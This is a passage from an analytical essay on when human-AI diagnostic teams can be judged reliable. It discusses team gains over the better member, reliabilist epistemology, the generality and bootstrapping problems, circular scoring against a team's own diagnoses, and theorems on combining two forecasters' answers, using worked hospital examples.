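So a gain is never evidence against a team once the regulator knows whether its better member meets the standard. If the better member meets it, a gain guarantees that the team met the standard on the cases tested. If the better member falls short, the likelihood ratio is (6/6)/(20/45) = 2.25, and a gain raises the probability that the team is reliable from 12 percent to 23 percent. A gain lowered the odds for the 100 teams as a whole only because most teams with gains have weak members, and few teams with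 weak members are reliable. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The same reasoning works for any standard, if the measured error rates are close to the long-run ones. Ferrario and colleagues can use it as a good answer to the likelihood-ratio argument, but it also suggests that their account needs another condition. A gain is strong evidence of reliability when the better member already meets the standard, but it may leave reliability unlikely when neither member does, as with the team that errs on 38 percent of scans.

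Sometimes the standard is what a qualified clinician achieves unaided. Any team with a gain meets that standard, but augmentation would be enough, because any team that outperforms the clinician meets it whether or not it also beats the AI.

The seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalyzed allow a small check on whether gains are associated with less accurate teams. The percentages below come from their counts.

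| Task | Better member's error | Team's error | Team gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 21.2% | 11.8% | 9.4 |
| Ulcerative colitis endoscopy | 17.4% | 15.8% | 1.6 |
| Small bowel endoscopy | 19.2% | 19.7% | −0.5 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 23.1% | 19.8% | 3.4 |
| Colonoscopy, bleeding | 16.5% | 22.1% | −5.6 |
| Knee MRI | 19.8% | 22.7% | −3.0 |
| ECG | 30.0% | 33.6% | −3.6 |

Here the more accurate teams show the gains, the opposite of the invented example. This is probably because none of these teams had a nearly perfect member. The better members' error rates ranged from about 17 to 30 percent, so every team had plenty of room for a gain, and the teams differed mainly in how well the doctors used the advice. Seven studies, five of them with simulated AIs, are too few to show which pattern is more common. A regulator who reviews teams with very different members could well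 see the reverse.

### What the error rate leaves out

A regulator who looked only at the team's error rate, and ignored its members, would miss a difference that matters to a patient whose doctor has just overruled the AI. The small bowel and colorectal teams had almost exactly the same error rate. But when the colorectal endoscopists stuck to their own answer against the AI's, they were right 79 percent of the time (954 of 1,205 occasions), while the small bowel team was right only 49 percent of the time (336 of 686).

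Campagner and colleagues prove that this difference is closely connected to the gain. Suppose the AI is the better member and the team always keeps any answer the person and the AI agree on. Then the team shows a gain exactly when the person overrules the AI correctly more often than mistakenly. If the person is the better member, the gain depends instead on whether correct switches to the AI's answer outnumber mistaken ones. In either case, a team with a gain resolves both kinds of disagreement correctly more often than not.

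Real teams sometimes abandon an answer that the human and the AI share. The colorectal endoscopists did so in about 4 percent of their readings, changing from wrong to right 245 times and from right to wrong 173 times. Overall, they made 359 fewer errors than in their own first answers, and these changes account for a net 72 of that reduction. The other 287 came from following the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. In the spinal X-ray study, orthopedists lost more than they gained by abandoning shared answers, but they resolved disagreements so well that the team still had the largest gain of the seven.

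A gain is therefore some evidence that the team is catching errors, since not every sensible way of combining two opinions produces one. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) studied fixed rules that turn the members' probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. They assumed that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events a member calls 80 percent likely happen 80 percent of the time. Even then, a rule will sometimes do worse than the least accurate member unless it almost always defers to the same member. They suggest that it is safer for one member to correct only the other's obvious errors.

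However, a gain doesn't show that people are good at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Xu and colleagues showed people the model's suggestions on the low-confidence questions, accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise could easily have been chance. People improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions. They were only slightly more accurate than the model, so they avoided only slightly more of its mistakes than they added of their own.

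The absence of a gain can be a warning even when the team is highly reliable. In the earlier example with the stronger AI, the team was right on 98.8 percent of scans, but the clinician overruled the AI on 14 scans and was right on only 6. If a patient learns that the clinician overruled the AI, their diagnosis is more likely to be wrong than right.

Reliabilism has some room for this kind of comparison. Goldman imagined a man, Jones, whose parents convincingly but falsely tell him that he had amnesia at the age of seven and that his memories of that time are almost all mistaken. Jones keeps believing the memories, which are accurate. Goldman thought these beliefs were unjustified, even though a reliable process produced them, because Jones ignored evidence he should have used. Goldman therefore tentatively added the condition that the person must have had no other reliable process available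 that would have led them to give up the belief.

For a patient who knows that the AI disagreed with the clinician, taking the AI's reading into account looks like such a process. Goldman didn't require people to gather new evidence, so a patient who has never heard of the AI's reading may still have a justified belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that later philosophers have found counterexamples to the condition. Even if the condition is sound, it undermines only the diagnoses on which the AI and the clinician disagree. It gives no reason to doubt the other 986, most of which are correct, just because the AI's average is slightly better than the team's.

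### When the measured error rate is enough

Calculating a team gain requires knowing the team's error rate. Suppose the hospital has tested a team on many thousands of representative scans and found that it errs on 1.2 percent. The team meets a standard that allows 5 percent, and learning the AI's error rate wouldn't change that. For judging overall reliability under unchanged conditions, the objection is correct and the gain is redundant.

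The comparison can still help when there are few labeled cases. Suppose the hospital has biopsy results for only 100 new scans, and the team errs on 3 of them, which seems to meet the standard. The AI has a long record of erring on 4 percent of similar scans, but it errs on only 1 of these 100. It would do that well by chance on about 9 percent of batches, so this batch was probably easier than usual. The team's error rate on this batch was 2 points higher than the AI's. Adding those 2 points to the AI's usual 4 percent gives an estimated team error rate of 6 percent, which is above the limit. A difference of two scans is weak evidence, but it is a reason to collect more labels before approving the team.

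The comparison may also matter if conditions change. Suppose two teams both err on 9 percent of scans. In one, the AI errs on 9 percent and the clinician signs whatever it reports. In the other, the AI errs on 12 percent and the clinician corrects some of its mistakes. If the vendor releases a faulty update, the first clinician will pass on every new mistake, while the second might catch some. But the second clinician might not recognize a new kind of mistake, so the team's gain over its AI is only a weak reason to expect it to cope better.

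Finally, a hospital choosing a protocol needs to compare the options. A team that errs on 1.2 percent of scans may be reliable, but a hospital that can legally use the AI alone would make 2 fewer errors per 1,000 scans by doing so. This is a reason to change the protocol, but not to disbelieve the team's diagnoses.

### Comparing a new workflow with the old one

Even for that choice, the better member is often the wrong benchmark, because a hospital usually has an existing workflow and wants to know whether a new one would improve on it. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, distinguishes three comparisons, which the table applies to the hospital.

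| Comparison | Benchmark | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong complementarity | The better member, working alone under comparable conditions | Does the team beat both the clinician and the AI? |
| Architectural advantage | A specified alternative workflow | Does the team beat two clinicians reading each scan without AI? |
| Trajectory policy advantage | Other policies, each followed over time | Would five years with the AI bring better results than five years without it? |

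Most authors call strong complementarity simply "complementarity." Heydari uses "architecture" to mean how people organize the work, including who has access to the AI, what they see and when, and who decides.

A team can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the original 1,000-scan test, the team made 90 errors and the AI made 120. If the hospital currently has two clinicians read every scan and together they make 70 errors, switching to the team would make its results worse, even though the team beats the AI. If the hospital relies on a single clinician, augmentation is enough to improve its results. A trial can therefore be useful to a hospital without measuring complementarity. Heydari notes this of MASAI, a breast cancer screening trial that compared an AI-supported workflow with two radiologists working without AI.

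A comparison over time is harder because using the AI can change the people who use it. Heydari defines the advantage of a policy as its total value over time, with later results counting for less, minus the total value of the best alternative policy from the same starting point. This comparison needs a separate history for each policy. If the hospital took the AI away after five years and tested its clinicians, it would learn what they could do after years of assistance, but not what they could have done after five years of unassisted practice. Comparing groups of clinics that followed different policies from the start would provide better evidence.

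All three comparisons are relative, so the original objection applies to each of them. A new workflow that errs on 38 percent of scans may be much better than one that errs on 45 percent, but it is still a poor basis for a diagnosis. A regulator with a fixed standard can rely on evidence that a new workflow beats the old one only if the old one already met the standard.

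## The objection that a record of success is not enough

Several philosophers think a team's low error rate is not enough to justify a patient in believing its diagnoses. People who look only at the error rate assume that it is. According to *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, most people implicitly take this attitude to machine learning. They can't see how a system works, but they accept its outputs because it seems to be a reliable process.

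Vandenburgh (2023) argues that a system can produce a high proportion of correct outputs and still rely on the wrong features or perform worse in other settings. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, describes a program that learned to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. It could do well as long as the photographs of wolves showed snow. Vandenburgh holds that trust requires being in a position to know that an output is correct, and that knowledge requires both the right reasons and robustness to error.

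A team can have the same problem. Suppose a hospital sends its most worrying patients to a newer scanner, and the AI has learned to recognize that scanner's images. The team might show a real gain on 1,000 past scans, because the scanner type carries information that the clinician ignored. The gain would disappear when the hospital replaced its last older scanner. A reliabilist can answer that the process never tended to be right across an appropriate range of cases, and that this wasn't visible in the record, but then the hospital still needs something besides the record to judge whether the process is reliable.

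### How indicators support a diagnosis

Durán's indicators are meant to supply what the record leaves out, but Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, questioned whether they can. One challenge is how warrant, or whatever justifies a belief, is transmitted. The vendor's published studies and the staff's training certificates are facts about researchers and courses. It isn't obvious how they justify anyone in believing the reading of scan 1,001, or which properties make a system reliable when it is. Two hospitals might send their clinicians on the same course, and both teams might do well afterwards, one because its clinicians learned to catch the AI's mistakes and the other only because its scans are easy. Both hospitals can report the training, but it improved only one of the teams.

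Ferrario and colleagues reply that claims of reliability should rest on many indicators, which institutions report in checklists and outsiders can contest. This gives critics more to examine, but it doesn't explain how any indicator supports a diagnosis. A better answer is to separate the causes of reliability from the signs of it. Good training can make a team more reliable, but a history of team gains can only indicate that it is, just as a thermometer can show that a room is warm without heating it. Ferrario and colleagues blur this distinction by insisting that complementarity is only evidence while also writing that a team's reliability is "granted by reliability indicators."

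Alvarado also argued that some internal features of a system are essential to its reliability. Ferrario and colleagues don't deny that such features matter, but they treat access to them as one contribution among many, and often an optional one. The scanner example suggests that access is optional only if external tests are varied enough to expose the same problems. Another 10,000 scans from the same two machines would not reveal the problem. Someone who examined which parts of the image influenced the AI might find it, but so might someone who tested the AI on patients randomly assigned to the scanners.

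Durán's comparison of algorithms with microscopes is also open to some doubt. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argued that the principles that entitle scientists to rely on deep learning are philosophically new. If so, an account of why we trust older instruments may not apply to neural networks.

### Finding the cause of a serious error

Alvarado's remaining objection is that outsiders struggle to diagnose errors in an opaque system. Durán quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who said that deep learning usually gives the right results, but when it doesn't, its users don't know what went wrong. The fault could lie in the program, the method, or a change in the environment.

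The philosopher Paul Humphreys thought that a single mistake, if serious enough, is reason to stop regarding a system as reliable, even though it hardly changes the error rate. For example, a face recognition system with an excellent record might identify an innocent person as the suspect in a crime.

In reply, Durán distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. If independent runs under similar conditions produce the same serious error, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation. The next step is to trace the error to a reliability indicator that was inadequate, incorrect or missing:

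- An indicator is inadequate if it supports reliability only under limited conditions. Tests of face recognition on uncovered faces became inadequate when people put on masks during the pandemic.
- An indicator is incorrect if it is the wrong kind of support for the claim. Durán's example is the accuracy score of the network that sorted ID photos into criminals and non-criminals.
- An indicator was missing in the case of NarxCare, a system that wrongly flagged a patient named Kathryn for drug misuse. Her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name, and nobody had considered this when judging the system's reliability.

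This method is useful for classifying failures but not for finding them. Someone had to discover the pets' prescriptions before anyone could say which indicator was missing. Durán acknowledges this limit, since the paper is about when to suspend or revise a judgment of reliability, and only tangentially about how to design a better system.

The rerun test also works badly for teams. Many programs return the same answer for the same scan, so they repeat any mistake. A clinician may also remember the scan. Some failures can't be rerun at all. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch because software from the older Ariane 4 tried to store a number that was too large. A reviewer raised this case, and Durán answered that it is better understood as an incorrect indicator than as bad luck.

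Ferrario and colleagues rely instead on monitoring, rules for escalating difficult cases, and control of updates, so that institutions can anticipate and detect failures. The data needed to measure a team gain can also help locate these failures. A hospital that stores the clinician's first answer, the AI's answer and the final one can see whether a missed tumor began with the AI, the clinician, or the way they settled a disagreement, though not why the AI was wrong.

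### The people and the stakes

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept much of Durán's approach but think it needs more attention to people. Their main example is KIARA, a project to develop a robot that helps emergency services deal with hazards such as dirty bombs. Such a robot might label an object on the operator's screen "door, 100%." An inexperienced operator could conclude that it is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limitations would be more cautious. The software does the same thing in both cases, but one person may form beliefs reliably while the other does not. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that reliability belongs to the whole process that ends in a person's belief, and that it varies with that person's knowledge and skills.

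Durán acknowledges that the process includes both the algorithm and the context in which people use it. Schmidt and Blatt complain that he doesn't work out what follows from this. Ferrario and colleagues work out the consequences for the clinician, whom they include in the process, but they leave their third party outside it.

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required rate of true beliefs should rise with the ethical stakes. In a familiar example they borrow, someone remembers that the bank is open on Saturdays and decides to deposit a check then rather than wait in line on Friday. If a late deposit means a small fine, we would probably say that the person knows the bank will be open. If a late deposit would be disastrous, we might say that they don't know until they have checked the current hours. The view that practical stakes affect knowledge, called pragmatic encroachment, is controversial.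 Its opponents can say that the person is equally justified in both cases but needs better justification before acting in the second. Either way, a hospital might accept a 9 percent error rate for sorting scans by urgency but not for deciding who gets surgery. Schmidt and Blatt add that false positives and false negatives may need separate limits, as may error rates for different social groups.

Their other argument is about access to reasons. An all-knowing observer could say that a police officer's belief is justified because the robot and the officer in fact form a reliable process. But nobody who has to decide whether to send the robot into a building has that knowledge, so a theory meant to guide action must require internal justification, meaning reasons that the person can grasp and give to others. Schmidt and Blatt say that the original version of computational reliabilism already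 required such reasons, which makes it a hybrid theory.

Most patients and users can't assess the reasons themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want certifiers to do it for them. These would be institutions that apply recognized standards under constant expert scrutiny. They would examine users' training as well as the technology. They would also need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, a document that describes a system's main components, how they interact, the problems developers foresee, and what the developers have done about those problems. Requiring this document is a partial concession to Alvarado, whom they quote on the need to know "the sources and the nature of possible errors." It calls for some knowledge of how a system works internally, though far less than a full explanation of each output.

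### A patient who has never seen the evidence

Under Ferrario and colleagues' definition, a third party's justification depends only on whether the interaction is reliable, which seems to make all of this unnecessary. Suppose one patient has read the hospital's completed checklist and another has never heard of it. Both are justified if the team is reliable and neither is if it is unreliable, so the checklist makes no difference to their justification.

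Ferrario and colleagues don't write as if they believe this. They think Lloyd, who copies Jack's homework, would have stronger reasons if people had tested Jack's language model extensively on mathematics and lecturers had endorsed it. But testing the model would only give Lloyd more evidence, without changing how often Jack and the model get the exercises right. They seem to use two notions of justification, one that depends on what the team is like and another that depends on what the third party has reason to think.

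The definition also leaves out how the patient comes to believe the diagnosis. Suppose a patient believes anyone in a white coat, including actors in the hospital's training exercises, and happens to get a diagnosis from a reliable team. The patient's belief is justified under the definition. But under Goldman's theory, justification depends on the process that caused the belief, which includes the patient's habit of trusting white coats, and that habit may be quite unreliable. Schmidt and Blatt make the same point about the robot's operator.

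The opposite problem arises when a regulator examines excellent evidence that a team is reliable, but the team turns out to be unreliable. Under the definition, the regulator's belief was never justified. It seems more natural to say that the regulator was justified but wrong.

The definition works better as an account of what the patient hopes is true of the team than as a rule for deciding what to believe. On this reading, some indicators, such as training and monitoring, help make the team reliable, while others, such as a history of gains, help people find out whether it is. A patient who has seen none of these indicators can still have good reason to believe the diagnosis if a competent certifier has seen them and the patient has grounds for trusting the certifier. This fits Ferrario and colleagues' aims, since they designed the checklist partly for third parties who "otherwise lack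 direct epistemic access" to the evidence.

### Which process the record belongs to

Anyone who examines the record must decide which type of process it is a record of. This is the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). They argued that reliabilism is "radically incomplete" without a principled way to pick the type of process that a particular belief comes from. For teams, the choice of type can change both the error rate and whether there is a gain or a loss.

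Suppose scan 1,001 comes from a patient aged 35. The figures below are invented, though the first two rows use counts from the earlier examples. The AI is the better member of the team in every row.

| Type of process | Scans | Team's error | AI's error | Team gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This clinician with this version, patients under 40 | 200 | 15% | 10% | −5 |
| This clinician with this version, all patients | 1,000 | 9% | 12% | 3 |
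| All trained clinicians with this version | 10,000 | 11% | 12% | 1 |
| Any user with any version | 40,000 | 15% | 13% | −2 |

All four rows can be accurate at once, and the reading of scan 1,001 belongs to all four types. If the standard is an error rate of at most 10 percent, the team meets it only in the second row. A vendor that advertised this clinician's results to untrained users would be citing a real gain that those users shouldn't expect.

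Ferrario and colleagues fix the task, protocol and AI but may vary the qualified people, which points to the third row. Schmidt and Blatt would want separate assessments for developers, highly trained users and average users. In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman (2023) argues for using small ranges rather than counting all possible runs of a process, which points toward the top of the table. Small ranges are more relevant to the patient but usually contain fewer cases. With 30 errors in 200 scans of younger patients, their long-run error rate could easily be anywhere from 10 to 20 percent.

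James Beebe proposed a statistical solution in 2004. Roughly, we should use the broadest class we can't divide in a way that changes the error rate. Age matters here, because this clinician's team errs on 15 percent of scans from younger patients and 7.5 percent of the others. The first row is therefore a better guide to scan 1,001 than the second. Taken literally, though, the rule goes too far, since we could always divide a class into the scans the team got right and those it got wrong. A hospital can avoid this by using only facts available before anyone checks the diagnosis, such as age and type of scanner, though it can never be sure it has found every fact that matters.

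Contextualists such as Mark Heller hold that the right type depends on the purpose of the question. This seems the most practical solution for institutions. A regulator who licenses a product for all trained clinicians needs the third row, while a hospital deciding whether this clinician should read scans from younger patients needs the first.

Baker-Hytch argues that for some beliefs with complex bases, none of the proposed solutions to the generality problem can succeed. A diagnosis that draws on a scan, a patient's history and a program's answer may well be such a belief. Critics who replace reliability with robustness face the same problem. Vandenburgh, for example, wants a system to work across counterfactual scenarios, but someone has to decide which scenarios count. Timothy Williamson, who analyzes knowledge in terms of safety from error in similar circumstances, has acknowledged that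 the problem arises for his account too.

A claim that a team has a record of gains is incomplete unless it specifies the people, the software version and the kinds of cases. Durán makes a related point about systems that are reliable only locally, using IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local clinicians' best judgment. The mismatch doesn't prove that the program was wrong, because the clinicians could have been, and settling that would require ground truth independent of both.

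### Why a team can't supply its own ground truth

The driver Roxanne, who checks her gas gauge only against itself, makes an obvious mistake, but a reliabilist has trouble saying what it is. Suppose the gauge works. Then her belief that the tank is full comes from a reliable process, and so does her belief that the gauge reads "full." By simple deduction, she concludes that the gauge is right this time, and after many such cases she concludes by ordinary induction that it is accurate. If reliable steps always lead to justified beliefs, her belief that the gauge is accurate is justified, although she has never checked it against anything else. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and Vogel presented it as an objection to reliabilism in *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000).

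In *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002), Stewart Cohen argued that the problem is wider and arises for any theory on which a source can give someone knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. Ferrario and colleagues' definition, read literally, has the same feature. A patient who was justified in believing each of the team's diagnoses without evidence could list 1,000 of them and conclude that the team had a perfect record, without checking any of them.

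Roxanne's perfect record is no evidence that the gauge works, because her comparison would come out perfect whether or not it did. The probability of the result is 1 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Durán uses a similar principle to argue that justifying a network's output by citing the functions that computed it is epistemically circular, and the principle applies equally to track records.

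Circular scoring hides a team's errors and also makes the team appear to outperform its members. A hospital that scores everyone against the team's signed diagnoses will find no errors by the team, but it will count a member as wrong whenever that member's answer differs from the team's. In the original 1,000-scan test, if the clinician and the AI were both wrong on 40 scans, they disagreed on 190. If the clinician settled those disagreements by tossing a coin, the team's diagnosis would differ from each member's answer on about 95 scans, and the hospital would record a gain of about 0.09. Biopsies would show that the same team made about 135 errors, more than the AI alone.

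Partial circularity in a record of success is easy to miss. Suppose a hospital orders biopsies only for patients whose scans the team reads as showing a tumor, and treats every signed "no tumor" as correct. The team actually errs on 130 scans, including 70 missed tumors. The AI had detected the tumor on 40 of those 70 scans, and the clinician's first answer had been right on 5.

| | Errors if every patient has a biopsy | Errors as the hospital counts them |
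|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 150 | 90 |
| AI alone | 120 | 130 |
| Team | 130 | 60 |
| Team gain | −0.01 | 0.03 |

The hospital has counted all 70 of the team's missed tumors as correct answers. It has counted the AI as correct on the 30 tumors that both it and the team missed, and as raising false alarms on the 40 that it found. As a result, a team that did worse than the AI appears to beat both members, and the clinician appears better than the AI. A larger sample from the same hospital would only make this wrong result look more certain.

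The remedy is to get the correct answers in a way that doesn't depend on what the clinician, the AI or the team said. A hospital can follow up every patient for long enough to see who develops a tumor, since it can't order biopsies for healthy patients just to score a program. It can also ask specialists who have seen none of the earlier answers to read a random sample of scans, including those the team cleared. But even if they haven't seen those answers, specialists who trained alongside the clinician may overlook the same kinds of tumors. The hospital will then count some of the clinician's mistakes as correct and some of the AI's correct answers as mistakes.

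## Whether a gain comes from the interaction or from combining different errors

If the hospital has independent ground truth and finds a real team gain, Ferrario and colleagues would take this as a strong signal that "the interaction protocol enables genuine epistemic gain beyond either component alone." They also say complementarity requires active interaction, in which the person and the AI exchange information. But their formal definition compares only the error rates of the human, the AI and the team, so a pair could satisfy it without communicating.

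### Gains without communication

Imagine that a clinician and an AI each forecast a patient's blood pressure without seeing the other's forecast, and a clerk averages the two numbers. Assume that both forecasts are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero, and that the errors of each have the same variance, σ². Let *r* be the correlation between their errors, which is 1 if the two always err by the same amount in the same direction and 0 if their errors are unrelated. The error of the averaged forecast then has the variance

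(σ² + σ² + 2*r*σ²)/4 = σ²(1 + *r*)/2

For an unbiased forecast, this variance is also the average squared error, so we can use it as the loss. If each forecast has an error variance of 100 (it is typically off by about 10 points) and *r* is 0.4, the averaged forecast has an error variance of 70, which is a team gain of 30. The clerk gets some gain whenever *r* is below 1.

A patient would be better off with the averaged forecast than with the clinician's or the AI's alone. But this gain shows only that the two make different errors. It isn't evidence of how well the clinician works with the AI, because the clinician never used it.

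Averaging can also make forecasts worse if one forecaster is much less accurate than the other. If the AI's error variance were 225 instead of 100, the averaged forecast would have a variance of about 111, and the hospital would do better to use the clinician alone. Giving the clinician's forecast about 80 percent of the weight would reduce the variance to 92, which is better than the clinician alone, but to choose that weight the clerk would have to know how accurate each forecaster is and how closely their errors are related.

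Something similar works for classification. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "oven," and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks classified the same photographs. A statistical model then combined the answers in pairs, without any person seeing a network's answer.

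The model estimated the correlation between the underlying scores that the two members of a pair gave to each category. This latent correlation was about 0.4 for a person and a network, about 0.7 for two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks. Combining a person with a network therefore had more potential benefit than combining two people or two networks.

Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" in a different sense from most authors. They mean that a person paired with a network beats both a pair of people and a pair of networks, which happened only when the person and the network were about equally accurate. But their formula for a pair's accuracy also applies to the ordinary comparison with the better member. For two equally accurate members with a latent correlation of ρ, combining them multiplies the strength of their evidence by

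√(2/(1 + ρ))

This is greater than 1 whenever ρ is below 1. It is the counterpart of the averaging result, since the fraction inside the root is the reciprocal of (1 + ρ)/2. In a task with two possible answers, two members who are each right 80 percent of the time would together be right about 84 percent of the time if ρ were 0.4, and about 82 percent if it were 0.7.

How the model combined the answers also mattered. On the most distorted photographs, a basic version that used only the two chosen categories was right 63.6 percent of the time. Adding both members' confidence and a correction for their typical mistakes raised this to 74.8 percent, an 11-point gain that came entirely from the improved calculation.

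The same differences may also explain how much people benefit when they do see an AI's advice. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) used data from 1,088 people who made yes-or-no predictions before and after seeing an AI's confidence. The AI's advice improved accuracy the most on the tasks where its confidence added the most information to people's first answers. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only four tasks and measures augmentation rather than a team gain.

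### The most that choosing between two answers can achieve

A clerk can't average "tumor" and "no tumor," so for a diagnosis the simplest way to combine two answers is to choose one of them. At best, the clerk would match the tougher, scan-by-scan standard described earlier and err only where both answers are wrong:

L(team) ≥ P(both wrong)

Subtracting both sides from the better member's error gives the largest possible gain:

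team gain ≤ min{L(human), L(AI)} − P(both wrong)

This limit is the share of cases where the better member is wrong and the other is right. In the 1,000-scan test, the clinician made 150 errors and the AI made 120, so the limit depends on how many scans both got wrong. The earlier examples assumed 40, and the table shows some alternatives.

| Scans both get wrong | Error correlation | Largest possible gain | Share achieved by a gain of 0.03 |
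|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 0.102 | 29% |
| 40 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 38% |
| 60 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 50% |
| 90 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 100% |
| 120 | 0.88 | 0 | Impossible |

If the human and the AI share 60 errors, the largest possible gain is 0.06, and the team's gain of 0.03 is half of that. The same gain would be mediocre for a pair with unrelated errors, but it would be the largest possible for a pair that shares 90 errors.

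A team can miss the limit by following the AI too often or too rarely, which *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) calls reliance loss, or by following it on the wrong scans, which the paper calls discrimination loss. With 60 shared errors, the clinician and the AI disagree on 150 scans, and the AI is right on 90 of them. Suppose the clinician follows the AI on 90 of the 150, but the AI is wrong on 15 of those. The clinician must then have ignored the AI on 15 scans where it was right. The clinician followed the AI the right number of times, so all 30 avoidable errors are discrimination loss. The framework's benchmark is a little easier to reach than the limit above. It is the performance of someone who knows how likely the clinician and the AI each are to be right on each scan, since nobody can know which one is right.

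The limit doesn't apply to a team that can reach an answer neither member gave. In a yes-or-no diagnosis, this means rejecting an answer that both members gave, as the colorectal endoscopists sometimes did. If a team gets fewer cases wrong than both members got wrong on their own, it must have done more than choose well between their answers. But even that improvement might not be due to the AI, because a clinician who looks at a scan again may notice something new without help.

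### Why no rule is safe for every pair

Combining different errors can be effective, but Peng and colleagues proved that it is nearly impossible for a fixed rule to guarantee even a decent result on yes-or-no questions. Their theorem covers every rule that takes the members' probabilities and always returns the same answer for the same probabilities. Such rules include averaging the probabilities and rounding, taking a majority vote among several members, and adopting the most confident member's answer.

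The members are all calibrated, so when a clinician gives a group of patients a 40 percent chance of a tumor, 40 percent of them have one. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it does at least as well as the least accurate member, whatever the pattern of cases. (This is much more specific than what philosophers mean by the word.) The theorem is that any reliable rule must defer to the same member on every case, except when that member gives a probability of exactly 50 percent or another member is completely certain.

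The invented figures below show how a sensible rule can fail. The clinician and the AI each give every scan either an 80 or a 40 percent chance of a tumor.

| Clinician | AI | Scans | Tumors | Average | Rule's answer | Rule's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 400 | 380 | 80% | Tumor | 20 |
| 80% | 40% | 100 | 20 | 60% | Tumor | 80 |
| 40% | 80% | 100 | 20 | 60% | Tumor | 80 |
| 40% | 40% | 400 | 180 | 40% | No tumor | 180 |

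The clinician and the AI are both calibrated. Each says 80 percent on 500 scans, of which 400 show tumors, and 40 percent on another 500, of which 200 do. Each alone makes 300 errors, but averaging their estimates leads to 360. Adopting the more confident answer also leads to 360, because 80 percent is further from 50 than 40 percent is.

Calibration holds across all the scans to which the clinician gives a certain figure, but not necessarily on the subset where the AI disagrees. The clinician's 80 percent is accurate overall, but on the scans where the AI says 40 percent, only 20 percent of patients have a tumor, so disagreement is a strong sign that there is no tumor. A hospital that knew this could answer "no tumor" whenever the two disagreed and make only 240 errors, for a gain of 0.06. It could learn this only from labeled cases that include both members' answers.

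Complete certainty is an exception because no further information can change it. If a calibrated clinician gives some patients a tumor probability of exactly 100 percent, all of them have a tumor, whatever the AI reports. This isn't true at 95 percent. Peng and colleagues' advice to let one team member correct only the other's obvious errors is based on this exception. In practice, few clinicians are certain only when they are right, so following this advice is safer than following other rules but not strictly safe.

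The theorem covers only what a rule can guarantee. Many rules still work well when the members' errors are independent, or when someone has learned from past cases whom to believe and when. The result also depends on scoring yes-or-no answers as right or wrong. If the hospital instead scores probabilities by their squared error, averaging the members' probabilities never does worse than the less accurate member.

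So a hospital can't assume a simple rule would have produced its team's gain. To find out, it has to apply one to the same cases and count the errors.

### A proposed threshold for error correlation

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) proposes a threshold for how similar two members' errors can be before a gain becomes impossible under rules that combine answers and confidence. The paper argues that most pairs probably exceed this threshold, which would explain why gains are so rare. However, its formula doesn't support its description of the threshold.

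They define error correlation as the correlation between one member being wrong and the other being wrong, as in the table of shared errors above. For two members who are both right a fraction *a* of the time, their formula for the threshold reduces to

*a*²/(1 − *a*)

The rule gives a correlation threshold of 0.5 when members are 50 percent accurate and 3.2 when they are 80 percent accurate. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the rule sets no limit at any accuracy above about 62 percent. But Guo and colleagues say that two members with 80 percent accuracy need a correlation below 0.8, and that nearly perfect ones "require near-zero error correlation." The 0.8 figure comes from a simplified version of the rule, in which the threshold roughly equals the members' accuracy. For nearly perfect members, that version would put the threshold close to 1, not 0.

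A footnote limits the formula to members who do little better than chance, which excludes most teams anyone would want to use. Even for such members, a related formula for the best possible team gives the wrong result in a simple case. Two people who answer by tossing separate coins are each right half the time, and no rule that combines their tosses can do better. The formula gives them an accuracy of 75 percent, which is what they would get if someone could pick the right answer whenever either coin landed on it.

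There may be no such threshold for equally accurate members. Both papers model confidence as coming from normally distributed evidence, and the formula from Steyvers and colleagues predicts a gain for such a pair at any latent correlation below 1, though the gain becomes very small as the correlation rises.

Guo and colleagues found evidence that similar errors make gains harder to achieve when they analyzed 4,000 pairs of people and networks from the photograph experiment. The 2,153 pairs with error correlations below their threshold gained 4.2 points on average, while the other 1,847 gained 0.3, which was not significantly different from zero. A designer can reasonably look for members who make different errors, without relying on the threshold to rule a team out.

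For highly accurate members, the main obstacle is still that they have little room to improve. If two members each err on 1 percent of cases and their error correlation is 0.5, choosing between their answers could at best cut the error rate to about 0.5 percent.

### What explanations added

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* is an early attempt to test whether better communication produces a gain. Its experiments predate widely available conversational AI, and the AI could only give advice. People judged whether either beer reviews or book reviews were positive or negative, or they answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT).

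The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, to leave room for a gain. The AI was right on 84 percent of the 50 reviews in each set and 65 percent of the 20 LSAT questions. The researchers also paid a bonus for judging more than 90 percent of the reviews correctly, which nobody could earn by copying the AI.
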